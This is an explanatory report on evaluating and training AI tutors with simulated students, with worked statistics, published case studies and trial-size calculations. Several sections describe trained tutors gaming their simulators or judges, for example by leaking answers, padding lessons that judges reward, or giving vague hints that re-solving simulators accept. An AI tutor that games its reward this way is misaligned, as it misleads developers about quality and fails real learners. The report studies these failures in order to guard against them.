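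Without those tutors, the results don't show that GPT-5.4 is a worse simulated student for training. The drop in accuracy from 75.7% to 71.6% is a difference of three ratings out of 74, which could easily be chance. The fall in personalisation may be another effect of answer leakage. In the researchers' separate test of how simulators respond to guidance, GPT-5.4 found the best move 97% of the time after direct correction, which typically names the move, but only 52% of the time after Socratic questions. A tutor rewarded only for the student's next move could therefore score well by naming it. StudentSim showed the same pattern, at 99.6% and 76%, but its tutor also had a strong incentive to ask questions.

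The raters judged the explanations, and no learner took a follow-up test. The simulated player only retried the same position with the guidance in view, which measures assisted success. A player can read accurate, well-written guidance and still make the same mistake in the next game. To find out whether players learned, the researchers would have to give real players new positions that require the same idea and let them choose a move without help. Yang and colleagues leave measuring real students' learning to a later study.

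## When the assistant overfits to the simulator

Every simulated learner scores some explanations higher than children's results justify and others lower. These errors matter more when an assistant trains on the scores, because training reinforces explanations that score well, including those scored too high. This causes simulator overfitting, in which the assistant's score rises because of features of the simulator that people do not share.

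### How choosing the best score favours errors

Choosing the best of many drafts carries the same risk as training, but the risk is easier to calculate. As an invented example, suppose an assistant writes 100 explanations of 1/3 + 1/4 and a team keeps the one with the highest simulated score.

An explanation's true effect is how much it changes children's success rate compared with the average explanation. Success rates run from 0 to 1, and true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1. The simulator adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each score. The errors are unrelated to the true effects, and both are normally distributed.

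The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the standard deviation of the simulated scores is:

√(0.1² + 0.2²) = √0.05 ≈ 0.224

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning explanation's simulated score is therefore about:

2.51 × 0.224 ≈ 0.56

True effects account for 0.01 of the total variance of 0.05, or one fifth. With normal distributions, the same fraction of a high score is real on average, so the winner's true effect is about:

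(0.01 / 0.05) × 0.56 ≈ 0.11

The team sees an improvement of 56 percentage points, but children gain only 11. The winning explanation is typically fairly good, but the simulator greatly overrates it. About one time in nine, it is worse than the average explanation.

Searching through more drafts helps a little but makes the score more misleading. The best of 10,000 explanations would have a simulated score of about 0.86 and a true effect of about 0.17.

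Halving the simulator's error to 0.1 gives about the same true effect (0.18) with only 100 drafts. The winning draft's simulated score drops to 0.35, so the improvement looks smaller with the better simulator. A team that chose between simulators by the size of the simulated improvement would pick the worse one.

Averaging several simulators can also reduce the error, but only the part they do not share. If four simulators have unrelated errors of 0.2, their average has an error of 0.2/√4 = 0.1. If half of each simulator's error variance is common to all four, averaging leaves that half at 0.02 and reduces the other half from 0.02 to 0.005.

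| Simulator used to choose from 100 drafts (invented figures) | Winner's simulated score | Winner's true effect |
|---|---|---|
| One, with error 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| One, with error 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Average of four, unrelated errors | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Average of four, half the error variance shared | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Average of very many, half the error variance shared | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| One, with no error | 0.25 | 0.25 |

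If simulators share half their error variance, averaging even a thousand of them would do worse than using one simulator with half the error. For example, if they all overrate long explanations, their average will too.

Training can do more harm than this calculation suggests, because the 100 drafts were ordinary explanations and training can move the assistant towards explanations unlike any it wrote before. Suppose each extra paragraph raises the simulated score by 3 points but lowers children's success by 1 point. After training has added ten paragraphs, the simulated score is 30 points higher and children's success is 10 points lower.

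A wrong model of the learner can make teaching worse even when the learner is very simple. Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018) analysed a program that chooses examples to teach a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The program can teach the target with a finite number of examples if it knows exactly how the learner learns, but its teaching is significantly worse if it doesn't.

### Quirks an assistant can come to rely on

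The calculation used random numbers for the errors, but a language model's errors usually have causes. The table lists four quirks that could affect an assistant's explanations, with a comparison that would reveal each one.

| Quirk of the simulated learner | What training could do to the explanations | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It corrects itself after any hint | Hints become vague or address the wrong mistake, with no loss of score | Replace the explanation with an equally long one about a different mistake. The score should fall sharply. |
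| It never tires or skims | Lessons grow longer, with more questions and smaller steps | End the lesson after as many messages as real students usually exchange, then give the test. A large fall in score means that the assistant relies on unusual patience. |
| It reads long text perfectly | Explanations grow longer, and the main idea may be buried in the middle | Add true but unnecessary sentences to a short explanation and test both versions on the simulated learner and on students. Only the students' scores will fall. |
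| It shares the assistant's vocabulary or training data | Technical terms and unexplained notation become common | Have a person reword the explanation in plain language without changing its content. If the score falls, the wording was doing some of the work. |

The first quirk probably comes from re-solving. Do, Sonkar and Sachan documented it in seven language models but didn't train an assistant on those models, so the effect on an assistant's explanations is a prediction. It is plausible because training will do little to keep explanations useful if useful ones get barely more reward than useless ones.

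*PEARL* provides direct evidence that training can lengthen lessons. It describes a mathematics tutor trained with reinforcement learning on conversations with simulated students. A judge model read each complete conversation and rated eight qualities, such as accuracy, guidance and emotional support. After the first version of this training, the average conversation grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, and the judge's average score rose from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100.

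The researchers then added a penalty for conversations longer than the shortest completed one about the same problem. Together with other changes to the reward, this cut the average to 6.9 rounds and raised the score to 92.9. Most of the extra length had therefore been unnecessary, even for getting a high score from the judge.

Besides the simulated students' patience, the judge's scoring probably also lengthened the conversations, because it gave no credit for unfinished ones. The conversations grew even though the students' profiles included attention and perseverance, and a real twelve-year-old might well have left before the sixteenth round.

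The evidence for the other two quirks is indirect. In Furuhashi and colleagues' study, the language models that overrated highly detailed feedback were predicting ratings, not taking a test or training a tutor. Shared vocabulary is a plausible risk when the assistant and the simulated learner use the same language model.

The best-documented shortcut in trained tutors is still answer leakage, as in the experiments by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. Adak and colleagues list further hazards, including fake confusion and circularity between the simulator and the judge. Of their five hazards, they cite direct evidence from comparisons with real learners for only one, that simulated students learn differently from people.

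### Testing a teaching policy on several student models

Researchers met this problem before language models became tutors, when they were using reinforcement learning to find teaching policies, or rules for deciding what a student should work on next. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) proposes a check that a team can run before trying a new policy on students.

The matrix is a table with teaching policies along one side and several student models along the other. The team simulates every policy on every model and enters the predicted test scores. At least some of the models must not have been used to design the policies. A policy that does better than the usual lesson on every model is less likely to depend on one model's errors.

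The idea came out of a failed experiment with software that teaches fractions to fourth and fifth graders. The researchers fitted a statistical model, G-SCOPE, to data from more than 1,000 students. They used the model to design two adaptive policies, which chose each activity according to the student's progress. They compared these with a fixed baseline curriculum that returned to each topic several times.

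Doroudi's *Where's The Reward?* includes a table of predicted and actual scores on a 16-point post-test for the baseline and an adaptive policy. The table also includes predictions from Bayesian knowledge tracing and deep knowledge tracing, two models that were not used in the design. Deep knowledge tracing uses a neural network to predict a student's answers from earlier ones.

| Source of the scores | Baseline | Adaptive policy | Difference |
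|---|---|---|---|
| G-SCOPE, used to design the policy | 5.9 | 9.1 | +3.2 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 9.9 | 8.6 | −1.3 |
| Real students | 5.5 | 4.9 | −0.6 |

The real difference was not statistically significant. The study divided more than 300 students among five policies. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to +0.3 points, far below the predicted 3.2.

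G-SCOPE's prediction was only 0.4 points too high for the baseline but 4.2 points too high for the policy designed to do well on it. A team that checked the model only against students following the baseline would have thought it very accurate. A simulated learner could likewise predict children's results well for existing explanations but fail on explanations from an assistant trained on its scores.

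A team could have found a useful warning in the other two models, but only by looking at them separately. The average of the three predicted differences is +0.8, which still favours the adaptive policy. Choosing the model with the most realistic scores would not have helped either, because deep knowledge tracing, the only model that predicted the right direction, was the least accurate about the baseline.

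The researchers developed the matrix after seeing these results, so this case doesn't show that it can predict a failure. They did use it before running a second experiment. They chose a simple policy that gave students the quickest problems first and skipped any problem whose skills the students seemed to have mastered. The models predicted that this policy would beat the baseline by 0.31 to 2.23 points, and most predicted a gain of at least one point.

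In a trial with 220 students, the baseline group averaged 8.12 points and the new policy's group 7.97. With groups of equal size, the 95% interval for the new policy's effect is roughly −0.9 to +0.6 points. A benefit at the bottom of the predicted range is still possible, but a benefit of a full point is unlikely.

The models all made the same error. They relied on earlier data for how long each problem took students, and in that data students had often reached the quick problems after a lot of practice. The new policy ordered problems by these times, and when it put the quick ones first, students took much longer over them. The new students also differed from those in the earlier data, which probably made the predictions worse.

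The matrix's other case study used a concept-learning task, in which people infer a rule from examples. If 3, 7 and 11 fit the rule, a learner might guess "odd numbers", then switch to "prime numbers" after learning that 9 does not fit. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill used the matrix to identify a policy for this task that might help real learners, so the method can provide evidence for a new policy as well as evidence against one.

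Anna Rafferty and colleagues had made a similar check with such tasks. They simulated teaching policies under three theories of how people revise their guesses, then tried the policies on people. Policies planned with these theories were generally better than a random order of examples, but no single policy beat the simpler alternatives on every task.

Results in the wider literature are mixed. Doroudi found 27 studies that compared an adaptive policy of this kind with another way of ordering instruction for real students. The adaptive policy was significantly better in 14 and made no significant difference in nine. The other four found a benefit only for weaker students or only against some of the alternatives. Of the 14 successes, seven compared the policy only with a random order or another reinforcement learning policy, and these baselines are often easy to beat.

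Nine of the 14 used student models inspired by cognitive psychology, which is some support for building simulated learners on theories of learning. However, those studies mostly involved simple tasks such as memorising vocabulary, where the theories are strongest. All 27 concerned the order of activities, so the success rate may differ for explanations.

Teams can sometimes avoid a student model by reusing real students' records. In importance sampling, a team finds past students who received the lessons that a new teaching policy would have chosen, and gives their results more weight. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, used past data to choose policies for a fractions game, then tried the best ones on 2,000 students. The adaptive policy improved achievement by 32% over random and expert-designed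 alternatives, though they measured achievement by progress in the game, not by a follow-up test.

The method needs far more data as lessons get longer. If past students received one of two activities at random at each of 20 steps, only about one in a million followed any particular sequence. It also can't evaluate a newly written explanation, because no past student has read it.

### A tutor that did well with other simulated students

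*PEARL* reports a more recent version of this check. The researchers trained their tutor with one student simulator, then tested it with two simulators from earlier projects, MathDial and SocraticLM. The scores are average ratings of tutoring quality, out of 100.

| Simulated student | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own, used in training | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 |
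| MathDial | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 |
| SocraticLM | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 |

The rise on the tutor's training simulator was in the middle of the range, which is good evidence that the tutor did not depend on that simulator alone. If it had learned to exploit the simulator's quirks, the rise should have been clearly larger there than elsewhere.

However, the scores are ratings of the conversation, not of what the student learned. The judge used in training probably also gave all of these scores, because those for the researchers' own simulator are identical to the ones it gave elsewhere in the paper. If so, changing the student cannot show whether the tutor has overfitted to that judge.

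Two other results make that less of a concern. A separate judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the tutor 69.1 before training and 84.2 afterwards, a slightly larger rise. Experienced teachers, who did not know which tutor was which, also preferred the trained tutor to the untrained one in about two thirds of comparisons, counting ties as half. But the teachers too judged conversations rather than test results.

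A test on other simulators also cannot detect errors that all of the simulators share. In the invented example, the winning explanation had a simulated score of 0.56 and a true effect of 0.11. A second simulator with unrelated errors would give it 0.11 on average and expose the problem. If half the error variance is shared, the second simulator's average score for the winner is:

(0.01 + 0.02) / 0.05 × 0.56 ≈ 0.34

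The team would see the improvement shrink from 56 points to 34 and might conclude that most of it was real, even though children gain only 11 points. The three simulated students in *PEARL* all use language models, so they could share habits such as re-solving problems and reading every message carefully.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to keep at least one simulated learner out of training and use it only for testing. This learner should be as different from the training simulator as possible, such as another company's model or a cognitive model with explicit rules. If the assistant's score rises with the training simulator but not with the held-out one, the team should stop and find out why.

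A held-out simulator becomes less useful each time the team relies on it. If the team tries twenty reward formulas and keeps the one that does best on the held-out simulator, it also starts selecting for that simulator's errors. The team can limit this by reserving another simulator for a single test at the end.

Stopping training early based on human results addresses errors that the simulators share. The team saves a copy of the assistant at regular intervals during training and gives students explanations from some of the copies. The team stops training when the students' follow-up scores stop improving, even if the simulated scores are still rising.

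The human results contain chance errors too, so choosing the best copy can mislead in the same way as choosing the best draft. Suppose ten copies are equally good and 200 students test each one, with about half succeeding. The copy with the highest success rate will seem about 5 percentage points better than the average, just by chance. The team should retest the chosen copy on new students before reporting how good it is.

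Ratings are quicker to collect than follow-up scores, but they may be least reliable for early stopping, which compares successive copies of an assistant that usually differ only slightly. On 300 pairs of conversations, the *PEARL* judge agreed with teachers 82% of the time overall but only 69% when the two conversations were close in quality.

Factual accuracy needs its own check, because re-solving can hide a wrong explanation. Training can also lower accuracy. *PEARL* reports that its tutor's accuracy rating fell from 87.9 to 83.5 after initial training on example conversations, then rose to 94.0 after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, a team can check the assistant's calculations with ordinary software. In subjects without such software, it may need another language model, which Adak and colleagues warn can share biases with the simulator or the reward model. A factual check also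 can't detect whether a correct explanation is useless to a twelve-year-old.

The team can also retrain the simulator on students' responses to the assistant's new explanations. This corrects the errors that training has exposed, but further training may lead the assistant to exploit different ones. For example, the fractions researchers added the first experiment's data before choosing their second policy, and the models still overestimated that policy because of the error in timing. Retraining also changes the scale of the scores, so the team has to retest the old and new assistants on the same simulator before comparing them.

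Another option is to adapt the teaching to real students directly. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high school trial by Chung and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning adjusted the difficulty of practice problems based on students' interactions with the tutor. These students did better on an unassisted final exam than those who received a fixed sequence of problems. Choosing a suitable difficulty is a much narrower task than writing an explanation, and the system still needed months of student use to show a benefit.

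## How many human tests are still needed

A team can't yet rely on simulated scores alone, but it may be able to use them to test fewer people. The scores can make a human trial more precise and narrow down which explanations are worth trying on people. To judge how much either use reduces the number of people tested, the team has to know how many it would need without a simulator.

### The human-only baseline

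Suppose a team wants to compare two explanations of how to add fractions, and scores on the follow-up test have a standard deviation of 20 points. If one explanation raises the average by 4 points more than the other, the effect is 4/20 = 0.2 standard deviations. The number of students needed for each explanation is about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For d = 0.2, n is 392, so the trial needs 784 students. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many.

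Most trials are much smaller. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of ChatGPT experiments in which the median group had about 36 students. A trial with two groups of that size has 80% power only for effects of at least about 0.66 standard deviations, or 13 points on the team's test.

The formula also assumes that the team randomises individual students. If whole classes get the same explanation, each student adds less information, because classmates tend to score alike. With 25 students per class and 10% of the variation in scores lying between classes, the team needs 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as many students, or about 1,330 per explanation.

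### Correcting simulated scores with human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, combines many predictions with a smaller number of real measurements. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply it in *The Mixed Subjects Design* to experiments where a language model predicts people's behavior. They treat the human results as the standard and the simulated ones as extra information that may or may not help.

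For a follow-up test, the team would simulate scores for several thousand students from their school records and give the real test to a few hundred of them. The estimated average for an explanation is:

average simulated score of untested students + average of (human score − simulated score) among tested students

Suppose the simulated scores of the untested students average 70%. Among the tested students, the simulated average is 68% and the human average is 52%, so the simulated scores are 16 points too high. The corrected estimate is 70 − 16 = 54%. This is 2 points above the human average because the tested students' simulated average is 2 points below that of the untested students, which suggests that the tested students were slightly weaker. The team does the same for the other explanation and compares the two estimates.

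This removes the simulator's average error, however large. But if the simulator is bad at telling strong students from weak ones, the 2-point adjustment is mostly noise. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average of untested students − simulated average of tested students)

With λ = 1, the estimate is 54% as before. With λ = 0.5 it is 53%, and with λ = 0 the simulator has no influence.

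Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate how many people the best weight saves. If there are many more simulated scores than human ones, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human scores among students who received the same explanation. The number of people needed falls by the same factor:

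| Correlation ρ | Saving with the best weight | Students per explanation, best weight | Students per explanation, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | – | 392 | – |
| 0.3 | 9% | 357 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 294 | 392 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 141 | 157 |

The figures in the last column apply when simulated and human scores have the same spread. With a correlation of 0.3, the unweighted correction requires more people than a trial without a simulator.

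Ten simulated scores for every human score give 10/11 of the saving that an unlimited supply would give. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the gains levelled off at about 10 to 20 simulated scores per human score. The formulas were least reliable with fewer than about 25 tested people.

Correlation across students is the right measure here because we rank the explanations by human scores, although it was a poor way to judge whether a simulator ranks them correctly. A simulator that favours the wrong explanation can still reduce the number of people needed if it predicts which students will do well. The number would not fall if the simulator gave all students the same score for a given explanation, even if it ranked every explanation correctly.

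In practice, a model may only slightly reduce the number of human tests needed. Chen and colleagues planned a study of average blood pressure using a model that predicted blood pressure from age, sex, race and body measurements. The model explained about 26% of the variation and reduced the number of patients needed from 187 to 142. In a study of how common melanoma is, their most accurate image model reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed from 1,334 to just 1,296. The model distinguished cancers from harmless spots fairly well, but only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and its predictions correlated weakly with this rare outcome. A follow-up question that nearly every student answers correctly would cause the same problem.

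Most of the money still goes on people. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives an invented example with a budget of $5,000, where each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. In the best design, $4,850 goes on 970 people and $150 on predictions for 7,500 others. The variance of the estimate is about 48% lower than with 1,000 people and no predictions. This assumes a good simulator, whose predictions have correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77 with people's actual results in the two groups.

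### What a pre-test already saves

Measuring a simulator's reduction from 392 students per group overstates its contribution, because an ordinary pre-test also reduces the number needed. If pre-test scores correlate at 0.6 with follow-up scores, they explain 36% (0.6²) of the variation in follow-up scores. Adjusting for them cuts the number needed per group from 392 to about 251 (392 × 0.64).

Suppose the pre-test and the simulated score together explain 45% of the variance in human scores. Each group then needs 392 × 0.55, or about 216, students. The simulator reduces the group size by 35, which is 14% of the 251 students needed with the pre-test alone. If the simulator had used the pre-test as an input, its scores alone might have correlated at 0.67 with the human scores, and the team could have reported a 45% reduction.

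The overlap is likely to be large, because a simulator's information about a student usually comes from a pre-test or earlier answers. For example, a simple regression on earlier assessment scores might have predicted the Open University exam results as well as Xu and Zhang's simulator did.

In a randomised trial, the team can also use each student's simulated score as it uses the pre-test score, as one more piece of information about that student. It then needs simulated scores only for the students it tests.

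### When the correction works

Each tested student needs a simulated score produced from that student's own record, because the team needs paired scores to calculate ρ and reduce the variance. A hundred invented personas, like those He-Yueya and colleagues used, can provide an average, but the team can't match them to individual students.

The tested students must also represent the group the team wants to know about. Suppose that group is half beginners and half stronger students, and simulated scores are 25 points too high for beginners and 10 points too high for stronger students. The team should subtract 17.5 points from the average simulated score. If only stronger students volunteer for the test, the team will subtract 10, and its estimate will be 7.5 points too high. Adding simulated scores makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce this error. When the team compares two explanations,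 the error cancels out only if it is the same for both.

Van Loon and Kanopka also require that the simulator has not seen the results it predicts and that the same procedure produces the scores of tested and untested people. The simulator in *Classroom Simulacra* would be hard to use this way because it needed five of each student's answers from the test.

They recommend a pilot to measure the correlation before planning the main trial. A pilot with 100 people gives only a rough estimate. If it finds a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.63, so the reduction in human tests could be anywhere from 11% to 40%.

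### Screening explanations before testing them

A team without paired scores can still use a simulator to choose which explanations to test on people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, consider simulation useful for this kind of exploration but not enough to confirm an effect. They cite Cui and colleagues' analysis of 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that the effect exists in people.

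Suppose the team in the previous section's invented example uses simulated scores to screen the 100 explanations instead of simply keeping the one with the highest score. The team gives each of the top five to 200 students, asks one follow-up question that about half of them can solve, and keeps the explanation with the highest success rate.

| How the team chooses (invented figures) | Students tested | Average true gain |
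|---|---|---|
| Highest simulated score | 0 | 11 points |
| Five random explanations, 200 students each | 1,000 | 11 points |
| All 100 explanations, 10 students each | 1,000 | 13 points |
| Five highest simulated scores, 200 students each | 1,000 | 19 points |

Screening followed by a human test works much better than either alone. It also works better than simulating more drafts, since the best of 10,000 had a true effect of only 17 points. But if the simulated scores were unrelated to children's results, the top five explanations would be no better than five random ones.

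The team should also run human tests on a random sample of the explanations that the simulator scored badly. Otherwise, a simulator that underrates short explanations, for example, could keep removing good ones without anyone noticing. The sample should be random because testing only hand-picked, promising rejects would give a wrong estimate of how often the simulator rejects good explanations.

Suppose the team tests five of the 95 rejected explanations, and one of them works better than the explanation now in use. The best estimate is that the simulator missed a fifth of the 95, or 19 useful explanations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72%. If the team tests five rejects in each of ten rounds of screening and finds 10 misses among the 50, the interval narrows to between about 10% and 34%. Some of these apparent misses will be due to chance in the human scores.

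One round takes 2,000 students, 200 for each of the five shortlisted and five rejected explanations. With the pre-test described above, a final comparison of the winner with the current explanation takes about 500 new students. Testing all 100 explanations on 200 students each would take 20,000.

### When to repeat the human check

The 16-point correction in the earlier example applies to only one explanation. The simulator's score for the next one might be too high by 5 points or by 30, so a team that changes its assistant needs new human test results.

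Further training on simulated scores is a particular reason to test again, because it can increase the simulator's error, as the G-SCOPE experiment suggests.

Gains in simulation can also disappear with real students. *Learning to Prompt* (2026) describes a program that chooses a tutor's prompt to suit the subject. In simulation, it learned to pick the best or nearly the best prompts for the subjects reported. In a live trial with 359 Dutch high school students, its average score for teaching quality was 0.565, against 0.569 for the baseline.

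A new simulator, or a new version of its underlying language model, changes both the correction and the correlation, so the team has to estimate both again. It can do this by running the new simulator on the records of students it has already tested. It needs new students only if it used those students' results to build the new simulator.

A new subject or a different group of learners requires tests with new students. A simulator that works for fractions, for example, may fail for angles. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) points out that matching people on some tasks is not enough evidence that a model will match them on related ones.

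A repeat check can be smaller than a full trial. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 students are enough to estimate an explanation's average score to within about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a rise in the simulator's error from 16 points to 30, but not to reliably detect a 4-point difference between two explanations.

### A final test over five months

Before an assistant goes into wide use, the team also needs to know whether it helps over months of ordinary study. The trial by Chung and colleagues ran for five months in ten Taipei high schools in 2025. Students took a Python course on a platform with an AI tutor based on GPT-4o. The researchers randomised whether students got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, or in an order that a program adapted to each student. Students took the final exam on paper, without digital devices, and external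 graders marked it.

The researchers had first tried the adaptive program on simulated students built from the records of 37 pilot participants. It scored 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for a fixed sequence. But this score measured how closely the problems' difficulty matched the researchers' target, and they had designed the program to maximise it. The simulation did not predict exam results, and Chung and colleagues call the school trial their "primary validation".

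On the exam, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.156 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.30. This result covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. The researchers excluded 94 who had no exam result and 29 flagged for cheating, as planned. They also excluded 154 final-year students, who had the adaptive program for only about half of their course. Excluding them is reasonable, but with them included, the estimate falls to 0.116 and the interval just includes zero.

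The trial had about 385 students per group, close to the 392 needed to detect an effect of 0.2 with 80% power. If the true effect is 0.15, a trial of this size would detect it only about 55% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 700 students per group.

Background information explained 25% of the variation in exam scores, but adjusting for it reduced the variance of the estimated effect by about 13%, less than expected. This was partly because the adjusted analysis excluded 54 students, most of whom had not answered the background survey. A team that plans to use a pre-test to reduce the number of students it needs therefore has to make sure nearly everyone takes it.

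Finding out which students benefit takes an even larger test. The adaptive sequence raised beginners' scores by 0.215 standard deviations and those of students with some Python experience by 0.008. The difference between these effects could be due to chance, because its standard error was 0.135, twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between two equally large subgroups takes about four times as many students as detecting an overall effect of 0.2, or 1,568 per group.

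Chung and colleagues mainly compared ways of ordering problems, but they also randomised the AI tutor's teaching style and found no significant differences. One style asked students to explain their reasoning, and another acted as a "learning buddy". Students with the first style scored 0.10 standard deviations lower (95% interval about −0.26 to +0.06). Even with more than 700 students over five months, the study could not rule out a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two ways of explaining.
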